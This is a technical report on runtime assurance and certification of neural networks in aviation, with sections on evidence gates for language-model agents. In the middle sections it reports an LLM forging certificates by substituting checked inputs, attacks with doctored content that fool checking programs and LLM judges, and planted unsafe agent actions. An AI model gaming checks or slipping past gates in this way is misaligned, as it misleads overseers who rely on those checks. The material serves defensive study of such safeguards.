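Suppose a network controls the speed of a taxiing aircraft that must stop before a line. If the line is *d* metres ahead, the speed is *v* and the brakes can always slow the aircraft at a rate *a*, it can stop in time if

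*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

At 10 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. The checker must act earlier than that, because checking and switching take time, and the network may be accelerating the aircraft meanwhile. If the delay is *t* and the engines can accelerate the aircraft by at most *b*, the condition becomes

(*v* + *bt*)² ≤ 2*a*(*d* − *vt* − *bt*²/2).

With a delay of half a second and *b* = 1, the aircraft needs 32.7 metres. An engineer can prove that a checker using this rule will always stop the aircraft before the line. The proof depends on the brakes, the engines and the delay, but not on the network, so it remains valid after developers retrain the network.

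For more complicated motion, engineers may not have a formula for the envelope. Hobbs and colleagues describe a checker that instead simulates the fallback from the current state many times a second. It lets the network continue only if the simulated vehicle stays within its limits and ends in a state it can hold safely, such as a standstill for a ground vehicle or a circle at a safe height for an aeroplane. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that with such checks engineers don't need to verify the fallback in advance, so it can be a neural network too. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

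### What the applicant has to prove

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out the parts of such a system. ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft but allows its use on aspects of manned ones. The table restates the main requirements and gives an example of how each part could fail in the taxiing case.

| Part | What the applicant must show | Possible failure |
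|---|---|---|
| Input checks | The data reaching the checker and the fallback are valid and consistent | The satellite position is 10 metres off |
| Checker | It detects that the aircraft is about to leave its safe state, early enough to prevent it | Checking takes longer than the proof assumed |
| Switch | It passes on one source of commands, which only the checker selects, without a harmful jolt | The network's commands still reach the engines after the switch |
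| Fallback | It keeps the aircraft within its bounds from any state in which it may take over | The tarmac is wet |

The checker's guarantee depends on its assumptions about braking. If wet tarmac halves the deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the aircraft needs about 60 metres to stop. A checker that intervenes at 32.7 metres will then let it run about 28 metres past the line, even though every part works as designed and the proof contains no mistake.

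ASTM distinguishes the threshold at which the fallback takes over from the bounds that the aircraft must never cross. Crossing the threshold is part of normal operation. The fallback may then bring the aircraft back within the threshold and return control to the network, or keep control indefinitely. The system has failed only if the aircraft crosses the bounds.

The applicant also has to state where the proof applies. Let *F*ᵢ be the conditions in which fallback *i* provably keeps the aircraft safe, and *M*ⱼ those in which checker *j* provably detects trouble. The system is covered in

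(*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …),

meaning wherever at least one fallback and at least one checker work. If the checker needs good satellite reception and the applicant has proved the fallback only for dry tarmac, the aircraft may not use the network in rain or beside a terminal that blocks the signal.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the checker, switch and fallback in a runtime assurance system need the same design assurance level as the function they protect. The advantage is that, if the function needs level A, developers have to meet level A for a short conventional program rather than for a trained network.

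ASTM nevertheless tells designers not to use the method to make up for a badly designed network, and Hobbs and colleagues also want some confidence in the untrusted controller. One reason is that a poor network often triggers the fallback, and even a very reliable fallback will eventually fail if it has to act every few minutes.

### Systems that have flown

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects fighter aircraft from an untrusted controller, in this case the human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

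The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. By the zero-failure formula, this supports a failure rate below about one in 560 recoveries in situations like those tested. NASA, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving nine lives on the F-16 and F-35. These rescues show that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many times it should have acted and did not.

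Collins Aerospace applied the same design to a neural network that finds the centre line of a runway or taxiway in camera images and steers by it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three conventional checks on the aircraft's distance from the line, one using satellite positioning, one using simple line detection in images, and one using motion sensors. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and the system slows or stops the aircraft if it seems likely to leave the pavement. The developers deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, then ran it in the afternoon. The checks intervened and kept the aircraft on the pavement.

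*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a similar arrangement that the company later used for collision avoidance. The system predicts the aircraft's path under the network's plan and under a conventional backup plan, compares both with the other aircraft's predicted path, and selects a plan. The trials again included an intentionally defective network. A separate formal analysis had found that the collision-avoidance network sometimes failed to turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. This flaw would normally count against approval, but with runtime assurance the applicant can accept it if the backup plan handles those encounters.

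The hardest use of independent checks so far may be on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI agents have flown in mock dogfights against a human pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The team did not change the aircraft's "safety trips", automatic limits that take control away from the agent. One of the safety pilots on board told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven", yet every test was rated no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. Twenty-one flights are far too few to establish a failure rate, but the design did let the team change an agent and fly it again within hours. The pilots were also a second fallback, which an aircraft without a crew would not have.

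### Requiring evidence before a language model can act

The maintenance assistant has no braking distance to check, but a program can still control its actions. The assistant might be able to order a part or add a step to a work card, the list of tasks that an engineer signs off. A hallucinated part number would then matter only if the order went through.

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes such a barrier for AI agents that operate web browsers, email and documents. For each type of action, a schema lists the facts that must hold. For a part order, these might be that the part is in the current catalogue, that it fits the aircraft, and that an engineer asked for it. Separate programs look for each fact in the original data and issue a certificate if they find it. A gate allows the action only if every listed fact has a certificate, and it ignores anything the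 language model writes about those facts.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability that unsupported text unlocks an action *a* is at most

δ_schema(*a*) + δ_impl(*a*) + Σ ε_*p*.

The first term, schema error, is the probability that the list leaves out a fact that matters. For example, the airline might have forgotten to require that the part is approved for this engine version. The second term, implementation error, is the probability that an action gets around the gate, perhaps because the ordering system also accepts requests by email. The last term is the sum of the false-certificate rates ε_*p* for each required fact *p* that is unsupported. Each rate is the probability that a checking program certifies the fact anyway, perhaps because it misread a 1 as a 7.

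If the list is complete and nothing gets around the gate, an action based on an unsupported fact can proceed only if some checking program issues a false certificate. The probability of this is at most the sum of the individual programs' probabilities of issuing one, even if their errors are related. The sum can overestimate the risk, because when two required facts are unsupported, the gate opens only if the programs wrongly certify both.

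The bound is only as reliable as the estimates that go into it. To study schema error, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 list the required facts for 12 additional tools and compared its lists with 50 expert-defined facts. The model found 46% of these facts by strict matching and 88% by looser matching. After a repair process that ended with an expert's approval, the lists contained all 50. This comparison cannot detect a required fact that the experts also overlooked.

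One study of false certificates tested the checking programs with doctored pages and images, such as text with look-alike characters. At first, 15% of the attacks got through. After four repairs, none of 1,700 did, which puts the rate below about 0.2% for the 17 kinds of attack tested, though new kinds could succeed more often. In a separate stress test, attacks on the hidden structure of documents got past a document reader in 428 of 600 attempts.

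Asking another language model to approve each action worked much worse. A GPT-5.4 judge allowed 99% of the unsafe actions, and the best of four improved versions still allowed 79%. These cases involved deliberately misleading content, so they are weak evidence of how often a judge would miss an ordinary invented step. They suggest that the check should not depend on a model that reads the same misleading text.

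### Certificates that a model can forge

Even an exact check can certify the wrong thing. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026), a language model proposes designs, such as an electrical filter or a strand of DNA, and conventional software calculates whether each design obeys the relevant physical equations. The software can certify a design, report that the goal is impossible, or return "unknown".

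One test goal concerns two stars with fixed masses of 36 and 29 times the Sun's. The model is asked to verify that their "chirp mass", a combination of the two masses that astronomers infer from gravitational waves, is 50. The true value is 28.1, so the system should refuse. In the flawed version, the model sends two masses and a claimed chirp mass to software that checks whether they agree. The model can replace the original masses with others whose chirp mass really is 50, and the software will then certify the calculation even though it no longer describes the stars in the goal.

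In the corrected version, the software takes the masses from the goal and calculates the chirp mass itself, so the model cannot change the fixed inputs or supply the result.

| Test | Model can supply the checked values | Software derives them |
|---|---|---|
| Star problems, standard settings | 10 forged in 15 | Not tested |
| Star problems, more random output | 6 in 15 | 0 in 15 |
| Star problems, with a deliberate software fault | 3 in 15 | 0 in 30 |
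| All star problems | 19 in 45 | 0 in 45 |

The corrected version issued no false certificates in a wider set of 80 trials with two models and five scientific fields. Those trials alone would support only the claim that the forgery rate is below about 4%. The stronger argument is that no step in the corrected design lets the model write the value. This argument assumes that the software reads the fixed inputs correctly from the goal and that its equations describe the real object well enough. Vyas and Stoev point out that a certified drug formulation could still fail in the laboratory because of forces the equations omit.

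The corrected system also produced valid designs for 44 of 50 achievable goals, compared with 26 for the same model without the software. The corrected system wrongly labeled one achievable goal impossible and gave no verdict on the other five.

An airline could make the same mistake with its part orders. If the assistant supplies both the part number and the aircraft type, the checking program can approve a part for the wrong aircraft. The program should take the aircraft's registration from the work order and look up the type itself.

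### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics offers the clearest example of an independent check. In a proof language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel is correct, it rejects any invalid proof, whether a person or a language model wrote it, so nobody needs to know how often the author hallucinates.

A person has to read the statement closely to confirm that it is the one people wanted to prove, because the kernel does not check this. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that an aircraft's height minus the height of the terrain is never negative, and writes both heights as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement is then true for every pair of heights, even when the aircraft is below the terrain, and the kernel will accept a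 proof of it.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to check the calculations around a language model. Each certificate comes with a proof that Lean's kernel has accepted, and an audit lists every assumption behind the proof. The audit also catches any use of a placeholder that makes Lean accept a step without proof.

Koomullil distinguishes computational verification, which the certificates provide, from semantic verification, which they are not meant to provide. A certificate can prove that the claims in an answer have a combined support score of exactly 82.3%, but not that a diagnosis is correct. It also relies on named assumptions about language, such as that a model correctly judged whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim. If that judgement is wrong, the score is wrong even though the proof is valid.

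One of the certificates blocks an answer when the retrieved documents contradict too much of it. In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several passages to answer, it caught all the planted contradictions and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch them all. But an invented repair step may not contradict anything in the manual, so the airline would need a separate check that the manual supports each step.

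With another certificate, a kernel checks the conditions for an agent's action before allowing it. In a test with files on an isolated computer, it blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions and no legitimate ones, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. Koomullil had set a target of 95%. The kernel checked every condition it received, but some unsafe actions got through because the specification lacked the relevant conditions. This is the schema error in Zhang and colleagues' bound.

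### "Zero hallucination, by construction"

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), the software company FlowX.AI describes a system for banks and insurers. The company accepts that language models will always be able to produce unsupported text, but argues that a surrounding system can stop it from reaching the user unnoticed. The system's six layers are answers based on approved documents, restricted execution, checks of each output, abstention, a complete record of every step, and continuous monitoring.

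The paper's own reasoning does not support its title. It rejects relying on a single detector because any detector that misses some errors will let unsupported answers through at a high enough volume. It then gives the share that escapes all six layers as the product of their individual miss rates, assuming independence. Because each miss rate is above zero, the product is too, so the six-layer system will also let unsupported answers through at a high enough volume.

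Two of the layers, the record of each step and continuous monitoring, cannot stop the current answer. The record helps people investigate an error afterwards, and monitoring helps them prevent later ones.

The paper illustrates the system with an invented insurer whose software reads claim forms. The hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8% after an automatic correction, which the system evaluates on 50 cases. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Even in this example, other layers would have to catch the remaining hallucinations, and the paper reports no measured miss rate for those layers.

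Răduță and colleagues also state the more modest goal of making failures observable, bounded and correctable. Their design could well help with that, partly because conventional software searches the original document for each extracted value and can easily flag an amount that appears nowhere in it. This check could be close to exact for a claim amount or a part number, but it is much less exact for a repair step, which the assistant may word differently from the manual.

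### When the checker has no independent access to the truth

According to AFRL, Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain. It works because it does not have to recognise the ground in a picture. The taxiing system can likewise compare the network's estimate with a database of runways. Engineers can record the positions of mountains and centre lines in advance because they do not move.

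A program can't check the approach camera's obstacle reports against a map, because a map doesn't show a truck that drove onto the runway a minute ago. The program would have to find obstacles itself, which is the task that required a neural network. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a checker and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network, and describes perception as the hardest kind of function to verify.

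A second type of sensor can help. Radar does not register a dark patch of tarmac as a truck, though it can pick up false echoes, and vehicles with transponders report their own positions. But the designer must decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Sounding the alarm only when both report an obstacle causes fewer false alarms but more missed obstacles, and sounding it when either does has the opposite effect.

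A safety envelope still helps against phantom obstacles, because a climb can be safe to fly whether or not the obstacle exists. It does not help when the camera misses a real obstacle on the runway, because there is no manoeuvre to check and the aircraft continues towards the obstacle.

### Shared causes of failure

Engineers often use redundancy, where several components can do the same job, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. Redundancy protects much less against a cause that affects all the components. For example, running the same network on two computers protects against a broken chip, but if the network detects a truck that isn't there, both computers will report it.

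Suppose the camera and the radar each report a phantom on one approach in 1,000. If the causes are entirely separate, both report one on the same approach only once in a million approaches. If one phantom in 20 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as heavy spray, they fail together on at least one approach in 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

Small design decisions can give separate checks a shared cause of failure. The taxiing system's three checks use different sensors, but the image-based estimate resets the satellite-based position, and the motion sensors start from whichever of those two estimates is better. An error in the image-based estimate could therefore spread to all three. Motion sensors drift and need a starting point, so designers have a reason to link them to the other estimates, but an assessor should not treat the three checks as independent.

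In tests by Zhang and colleagues, some attacks fooled one of the checking programs every time, even after the repairs, but the gate still refused because the others gave different results. In another test, they attacked two unrepaired channels at once, and all 100 attempts succeeded. For the maintenance assistant, the library is the most likely reason that separate checks would fail together. If it holds a superseded manual, the assistant will give the wrong torque, and neither the checking program nor the engineer who opens the cited page will catch the error.

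### False alarms and missing fallbacks

A checker can be made safer by having it intervene earlier, but it then also intervenes when nothing is wrong. If the designer of the taxiing system always assumes wet tarmac, the fallback brakes an aircraft moving at 10 metres per second about 60 metres before the line instead of 33 metres. If aircraft normally approach the line at that speed, the fallback will take over almost every time. The aircraft is safe, but the network no longer contributes much.

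ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching between the network and the fallback. Auto GCAS acts only at the last instant so that it does not interfere with pilots flying low on purpose. Collins added the command to slow down, which gives the network and the checks more time to improve their estimates and avoids some unnecessary stops.

Barriers for language models have the same difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' browser test, the gate stopped all unsafe actions, but only 86% of the legitimate tasks succeeded. If an airline's gate refused one in seven valid part orders, engineers would probably start ordering by telephone, where the gate would not protect them.

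The design also assumes that a safe fallback exists. The assistant usually has one, because the engineer can read the manual. An approaching aircraft can usually climb away, but each new landing attempt uses fuel, so a system that approved each climb separately could approve more than the fuel allows. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies a similar gap in driving, where most checks cover immediate dangers such as collisions but not whether the vehicle can still complete its trip within its remaining budget.

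The checker can account for fuel if the designer includes it in the safety envelope, as Hobbs and colleagues do in a spacecraft example. It would then identify the last approach from which the aircraft can still climb away and land elsewhere. On the next approach, both landing and climbing away may be dangerous, and no proof can make either a safe fallback. ASTM's standard excludes operation outside the proven coverage, so the certificate would not cover that landing. The crew would have to decide whether to believe the obstacle report.

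## What regulators and standards bodies approve today

Aviation authorities have begun to accept neural networks, but only where a wrong output would do limited harm. They ask applicants to show that a network performs at a stated level, not that it never hallucinates.

### Which functions are eligible

EASA will initially refuse any learned component at design assurance level A or B, the levels for failures that could be catastrophic or hazardous. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will also accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct answer. Offline training ends before the network enters service, so its weights no longer change.

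EUROCAE and SAE International, which write many of aviation's technical standards, are preparing a joint machine-learning standard with the same limits, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on a draft, developers must still assess the hazards of each function and may not use the standard for functions rated above level C.

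Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's limit to a lack of operating experience and accepted assurance methods. The standards group, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for the two highest levels.

The limit also fits what testing can show. Supporting the usual failure-rate target takes 300,000 failure-free hours of testing at level C and 30 million at level B. Developers of conventional software can instead trace each part of the code to a requirement, but they cannot trace a network's weights this way. An applicant at level A or B would therefore lack both kinds of evidence.

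A safety analyst might classify four uses of a network as follows.

| Use of the network | Worst credible effect of a wrong output | Likely level | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a cruise altitude to the pilots | Extra fuel, slightly more work | D | Yes |
| Warns of obstacles while the pilots also watch the runway | Heavier workload, reduced safety margin | C | Yes |
| Steers away from reported obstacles close to the ground | Serious or fatal injuries | B or A | No |
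| Replaces the pilots' view of the runway in fog | Collision with another aircraft | A | No |

The second and fourth uses could involve the same camera and weights. The second is eligible only because the pilots are also looking for obstacles. If they come to rely on the detector and look less carefully, a missed vehicle becomes more dangerous than the classification assumes.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a learned component needs the full rigour of whatever level the safety assessment assigns to it. Making the network a small part of a larger system does not by itself lower that level, but the assessment can take independent protection into account. In conventional avionics, for example, two dissimilar components developed to level D can together support a level C function. Two networks might do the same, but networks trained on similar images tend to make similar mistakes, so the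 applicant would have to show that they rarely fail together.

It is less clear whether a level C network could work inside a level A function if a level A checker restricted its commands. In the presentation on the draft standard, the limit depends on the outcome of the hazard assessment, which covers whole functions, but is expressed as a level for individual components. Developers who plan to rely on an independent checker will need this clarified.

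EASA also classifies AI systems by the role of the human, on a separate scale from 0 to 3. In EASA's 2026 description, an AI level 0 system processes information without a link to decisions, and an AI level 1 system assists a person. An AI level 2 system can act automatically under human oversight, and an AI level 3 system may act with little or no human intervention during operation. The approach camera and the maintenance assistant both belong at AI level 1. A system that started a go-around by itself but let the pilots override it would belong at AI level 2.

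### From requirements to a trained network

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left arm goes down from the requirements for the whole system to the design of its smallest parts. The right arm goes back up as engineers test those parts, then larger assemblies, and finally the whole system against its requirements. A learned component needs additional steps because its behaviour comes from data, and these steps form a second V that turns the diagram into a W.

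According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first V in the draft standard goes from the network's requirements through data and training to a verified model, and the second goes from that model to working equipment in the aircraft. EASA's guidance describes a similar process.

The applicant first specifies what the network must do and under which conditions. For the approach camera, a requirement might permit at most one phantom vehicle per 100,000 daylight approaches to paved runways and set a separate limit on missed vehicles. EASA suggests that authorities also ask what the system should not be used for.

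An assessor can't trace a phantom back to a faulty line of code. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, reports that EASA also treats the stated conditions (the operational design domain) as a "proxy" for this missing traceability. The applicant shows that an output occurred in conditions the system was built to handle. This is much weaker than tracing code to a requirement, because a phantom can occur well inside the permitted conditions, for example on wet tarmac in daylight.

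The next stage concerns data. Developers need one set of images for training, another for comparing versions of the network, and a third for the final test. EASA's objectives DM-07 and DM-08 require applicants to define what makes the data good enough, including completeness and correct labels, and then check the data against that definition.

Completeness requires a lot of data even for a narrow function. Suppose the camera's domain includes six runway surfaces, five kinds of daylight and four kinds of weather, which gives 120 combinations. Supporting a claim that the phantom rate is below one in 1,000 in every combination would take about 3,000 independent approaches for each, or 360,000 in total. An applicant would probably have to group similar combinations and use expert judgement to justify the grouping.

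During training, developers have to keep enough records for an auditor to trace any version of the network from the raw recordings to the final weights. These records also help developers find the cause of a fault. If phantoms appear after an update, for instance, they can check whether the new version was trained on a batch of mislabelled images.

An applicant could also claim that the training software reliably produces safe networks. Objective LM-03 would then require formal qualification of that software. EASA prefers applicants to rely on this claim as little as possible and to concentrate on the fixed network that training produces.

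Developers then verify the trained network. Objectives LM-02 and LM-05 require suitable performance measures and tests on independent data that reflect operating conditions, and LM-04 adds the generalisation bounds discussed earlier. Applicants must also show that the network is robust to small input changes, noise, and adverse or abnormal conditions. For the camera, a developer might prove that slight changes in brightness never make the network report an obstacle in certain labelled pictures of an empty runway. Rain on the lens or a failed row of pixels is harder to describe in a formula, so tests could cover those cases.

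### From the trained network to the aircraft

Developers usually train networks on powerful computers with software unsuitable for an aircraft. They then convert the network for a smaller onboard computer, often by storing each weight with fewer digits. The conversion slightly changes the network's scores. If the reporting threshold is 0.9, an image of an empty runway that scored 0.899 before the conversion might score 0.901 afterwards, and the aircraft would report a phantom object that did not appear in earlier tests.

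Objective LM-06 therefore requires applicants to document each transformation and show that it does not make the network worse. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers can assess whether the network in the aircraft still matches the trained one only after integrating it into the whole system or its software. If they later change the onboard computer, they have to work out which evidence to produce again. The fault behind Tesla's 2021 recall, a communication problem between two chips, belongs to this half of the W.

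The applicant also has to provide explanations, which EASA divides by audience. Engineers and investigators need technical detail about why the network produced an output, along with recorded data for reconstructing an incident. Pilots and other users need brief information they can act on in time. For the camera, engineers could use a heatmap that highlights the pixels that contributed most to a report, while pilots might see only a box around the suspected obstacle and a warning about poor visibility.

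Explaining a network's output can help people find a hallucination, but it does not make hallucinations less likely. If the network mistakes a puddle for a truck, a heatmap of the image areas that influenced its output will highlight the puddle, and a pilot may take this as confirmation that a truck is there. When developers cannot fully understand the network's logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

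### Does learning assurance require the absence of hallucination?

EASA's definition of learning assurance calls for "an adequate level of confidence" that developers have found and corrected errors, so that the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance". A network that reports one phantom obstacle in 200,000 approaches would satisfy a requirement that permits one in 100,000. This definition is less strict than a goal in EASA's 2024 guidance, which lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges of machine learning. Taken literally, that goal would rule out every phantom obstacle.

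The presentation on the draft standard equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and "error acceptance". It also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements, including the permitted error rate. Pilots could then see an occasional phantom from a network that its developers and the regulator consider correct.

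The draft allows qualification with open problem reports, which are records of known defects that remain in the software. Conventional avionics also enters service with open problem reports when the applicant has shown that the defects are acceptable. For a network, a report might record that a certain pattern of tyre marks sometimes triggers a false warning.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level network

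The clearest approval so far is for a small network that Collins Aerospace developed to recommend an efficient cruise altitude to pilots. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose this function as a trial because it has little potential for harm: it only gives advice and is assigned to level D.

The FAA handled Collins's neural network through an issue paper, a document in which the regulator and an applicant settle how to show compliance when existing guidance doesn't fit. Collins first submitted descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment.

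Strictly, the issue paper approves a way to demonstrate compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can be used to certify new machine-learning algorithms. They also report that the network had to meet the usual assurance requirements in full.

This case is easier than that of the approach camera in two ways. Because the network imitates an existing algorithm, developers can in principle calculate the expected answer for any number of test inputs without human labeling. A conventional program can also reject a recommendation above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The camera's developers have no such algorithm to test against, and no simple limit separates a real truck from a phantom one.

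Europe may have approved a system since then, but EASA's recent publications do not mention one. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025, using special conditions and other documents written for individual projects. EASA's September 2026 overview of its recent AI work lists guidance, proposed rules, research and an ethics survey, but no approved product. The overview is not a register of approvals, so the omission is only weak evidence that none exists.

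### Judging the process or the finished model

The FAA and EASA agree on most of the difficulties but have approached them in opposite orders. EASA started with general guidance for all applicants. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects first, beginning with fixed networks in less critical functions, and to write broader standards later. It also sees lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights, as places to gain experience.

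This difference explains the FAA's main objection to the draft standard, which is that it emphasises how developers build a network more than how well the deployed network works. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. The table applies them to the approach camera.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Possible evidence for the camera |
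|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement between outputs and the correct answers in the data | Share of reported boxes that match a labelled object |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | What the network reports in fog, where the crew may not use it |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of error in use | Phantoms per 100,000 approaches |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How often boxes with a score of 0.95 contain a real object |
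| Sensitivity | Change in the output after a small change in the input | Whether slight glare can create a box |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Images for every permitted surface and kind of light |

The FAA has a strong point, because two teams can follow the same process and produce networks of different quality, and even one team can do this by starting training from different random weights. Since nobody can compare a network's weights with its requirements, good records of the process are also weaker evidence about the product than they are for conventional software.

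SAE and EUROCAE argue that the process limits development errors and contains the risks of a new technology. They scale the objectives to the severity of a failure and leave existing standards for the rest of the aircraft unchanged. They also set performance requirements, so they do not rely on process alone.

Examining the process also helps assessors catch inflated test scores. If developers tried many versions of a network on the same test and kept the best, an assessor who saw only the finished network and its score would overestimate the network's performance. The training and data records would reveal the problem. Judging whether the data are complete, as the FAA requires, also depends partly on knowing how developers collected them.

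At level C or D an applicant can supply both kinds of evidence, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis and cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate American and European requirements would force companies to repeat certification work, and that the expense could keep useful systems out of aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition under the existing US-EU aviation safety agreement.

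### The European rules in late 2026

No binding European rules specific to AI in aviation are in force yet. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes EASA as aiming to prepare for future requirements on AI-based assistance and "AI-human teaming", which correspond to AI levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as high-level and not tied to a particular technology.

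EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety. If it does, a network would have to meet the same failure-rate target as conventional equipment performing the same function, and failures caused by hallucinations would count like any others. The proposal responds to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which requires EASA to write the Act's main duties into aviation rules.

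The public could comment on EASA's proposal until March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. Ryan reports that a second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. According to Halldale, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits, with humans remaining the only decision-makers and AI restricted to supporting them.

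Until the rules are final, applicants can prepare with EASA's concept papers, which are not binding. Issue 02, from March 2024, contains the objectives described above. EASA warns that following this guidance does not guarantee approval. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and accepted comments until August 12. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. It also extends the guidance to AI level 3, including operations with no human present.

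The joint standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the working group was going through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The group's EUROCAE page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. Worked use cases and other supporting information are due in June 2027. After publication, regulators must still formally recognise the standard before applicants can rely on it as an accepted way to comply.

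The first edition will also leave out human factors and information security. The omission of human factors matters for the approach camera because the case for level C depends on what pilots do when the detector reports a nonexistent vehicle or misses a real one. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors, also due at the end of December.

### Language models and maintenance tools

Language models do not fit easily into a process that starts with carefully selected training data. An airline can document the manuals in its assistant's library, but it usually buys access to a model that another company trained on a vast amount of text. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, identify the lack of transparency about training data as one of five gaps in current assessment methods. Some developers disclose nothing about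 training, and even a fully published training set would be too large to examine.

Bena and colleagues also note that researchers mostly measure accuracy and performance and tend to neglect properties such as safety and security. They propose a certification scheme that links each property to specific evidence from the model's training, adaptation and use. Their experiment used an application that assesses the security of cloud systems, so it does not show that the scheme would satisfy an aviation regulator.

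EASA's 2024 guidance mentioned large language models but left them for later editions. According to mefby's blog post, the proposed Issue 03 includes them and allows ready-made models, with strict limits on how critical the function may be and a careful evaluation of performance. EASA also accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims instead for "bounded and managed uncertainty". That aim is incompatible with requiring proof that an assistant never invents a repair step. The blog post mentions no numerical limit on hallucinations.

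The proposal also includes credit for a "net safety benefit". If an AI system makes operations demonstrably safer overall, an EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one step, except for the most catastrophic failures. If EASA kept its present limit, this might make some level B functions eligible by moving them to level C. An applicant would then have to compare the accidents the system prevents with those it causes, and the number it causes may be too small to measure in advance.

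For the maintenance assistant, EASA's position on tools may matter more than either concept paper. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level matching the risk.

An airline could try to use the first option by letting the assistant suggest a procedure and requiring the engineer to work from the official manual. An invented step would then do no harm, because it wouldn't be in the manual. But the engineer can't tell from the manual page whether the assistant chose the right procedure for the fault. To verify the output fully, the engineer would also have to diagnose the fault independently, which would remove much of the reason for having the assistant.

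Human reviewers in the experiments often followed wrong advice, so the "fully" requirement is hard to meet. To avoid qualification, an airline would need evidence that its engineers do better, or a conventional program that performs part of the check. Otherwise the assistant needs qualification, and the airline has to show how often the assistant produces unsupported answers.

### Other industries

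Standards and laws outside aviation also allow some risk to remain. The table paraphrases what each asks for.

| Document or regulator | Field | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Industrial plants and much other equipment | Freedom from unacceptable risk |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | No unreasonable risk from shortcomings of a function that works as designed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | No unreasonable risk from errors of AI components |
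| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and other products | A well-supported argument that the product is acceptably safe |
| US Food and Drug Administration | Medical devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | An appropriate level of accuracy and an acceptable remaining risk |

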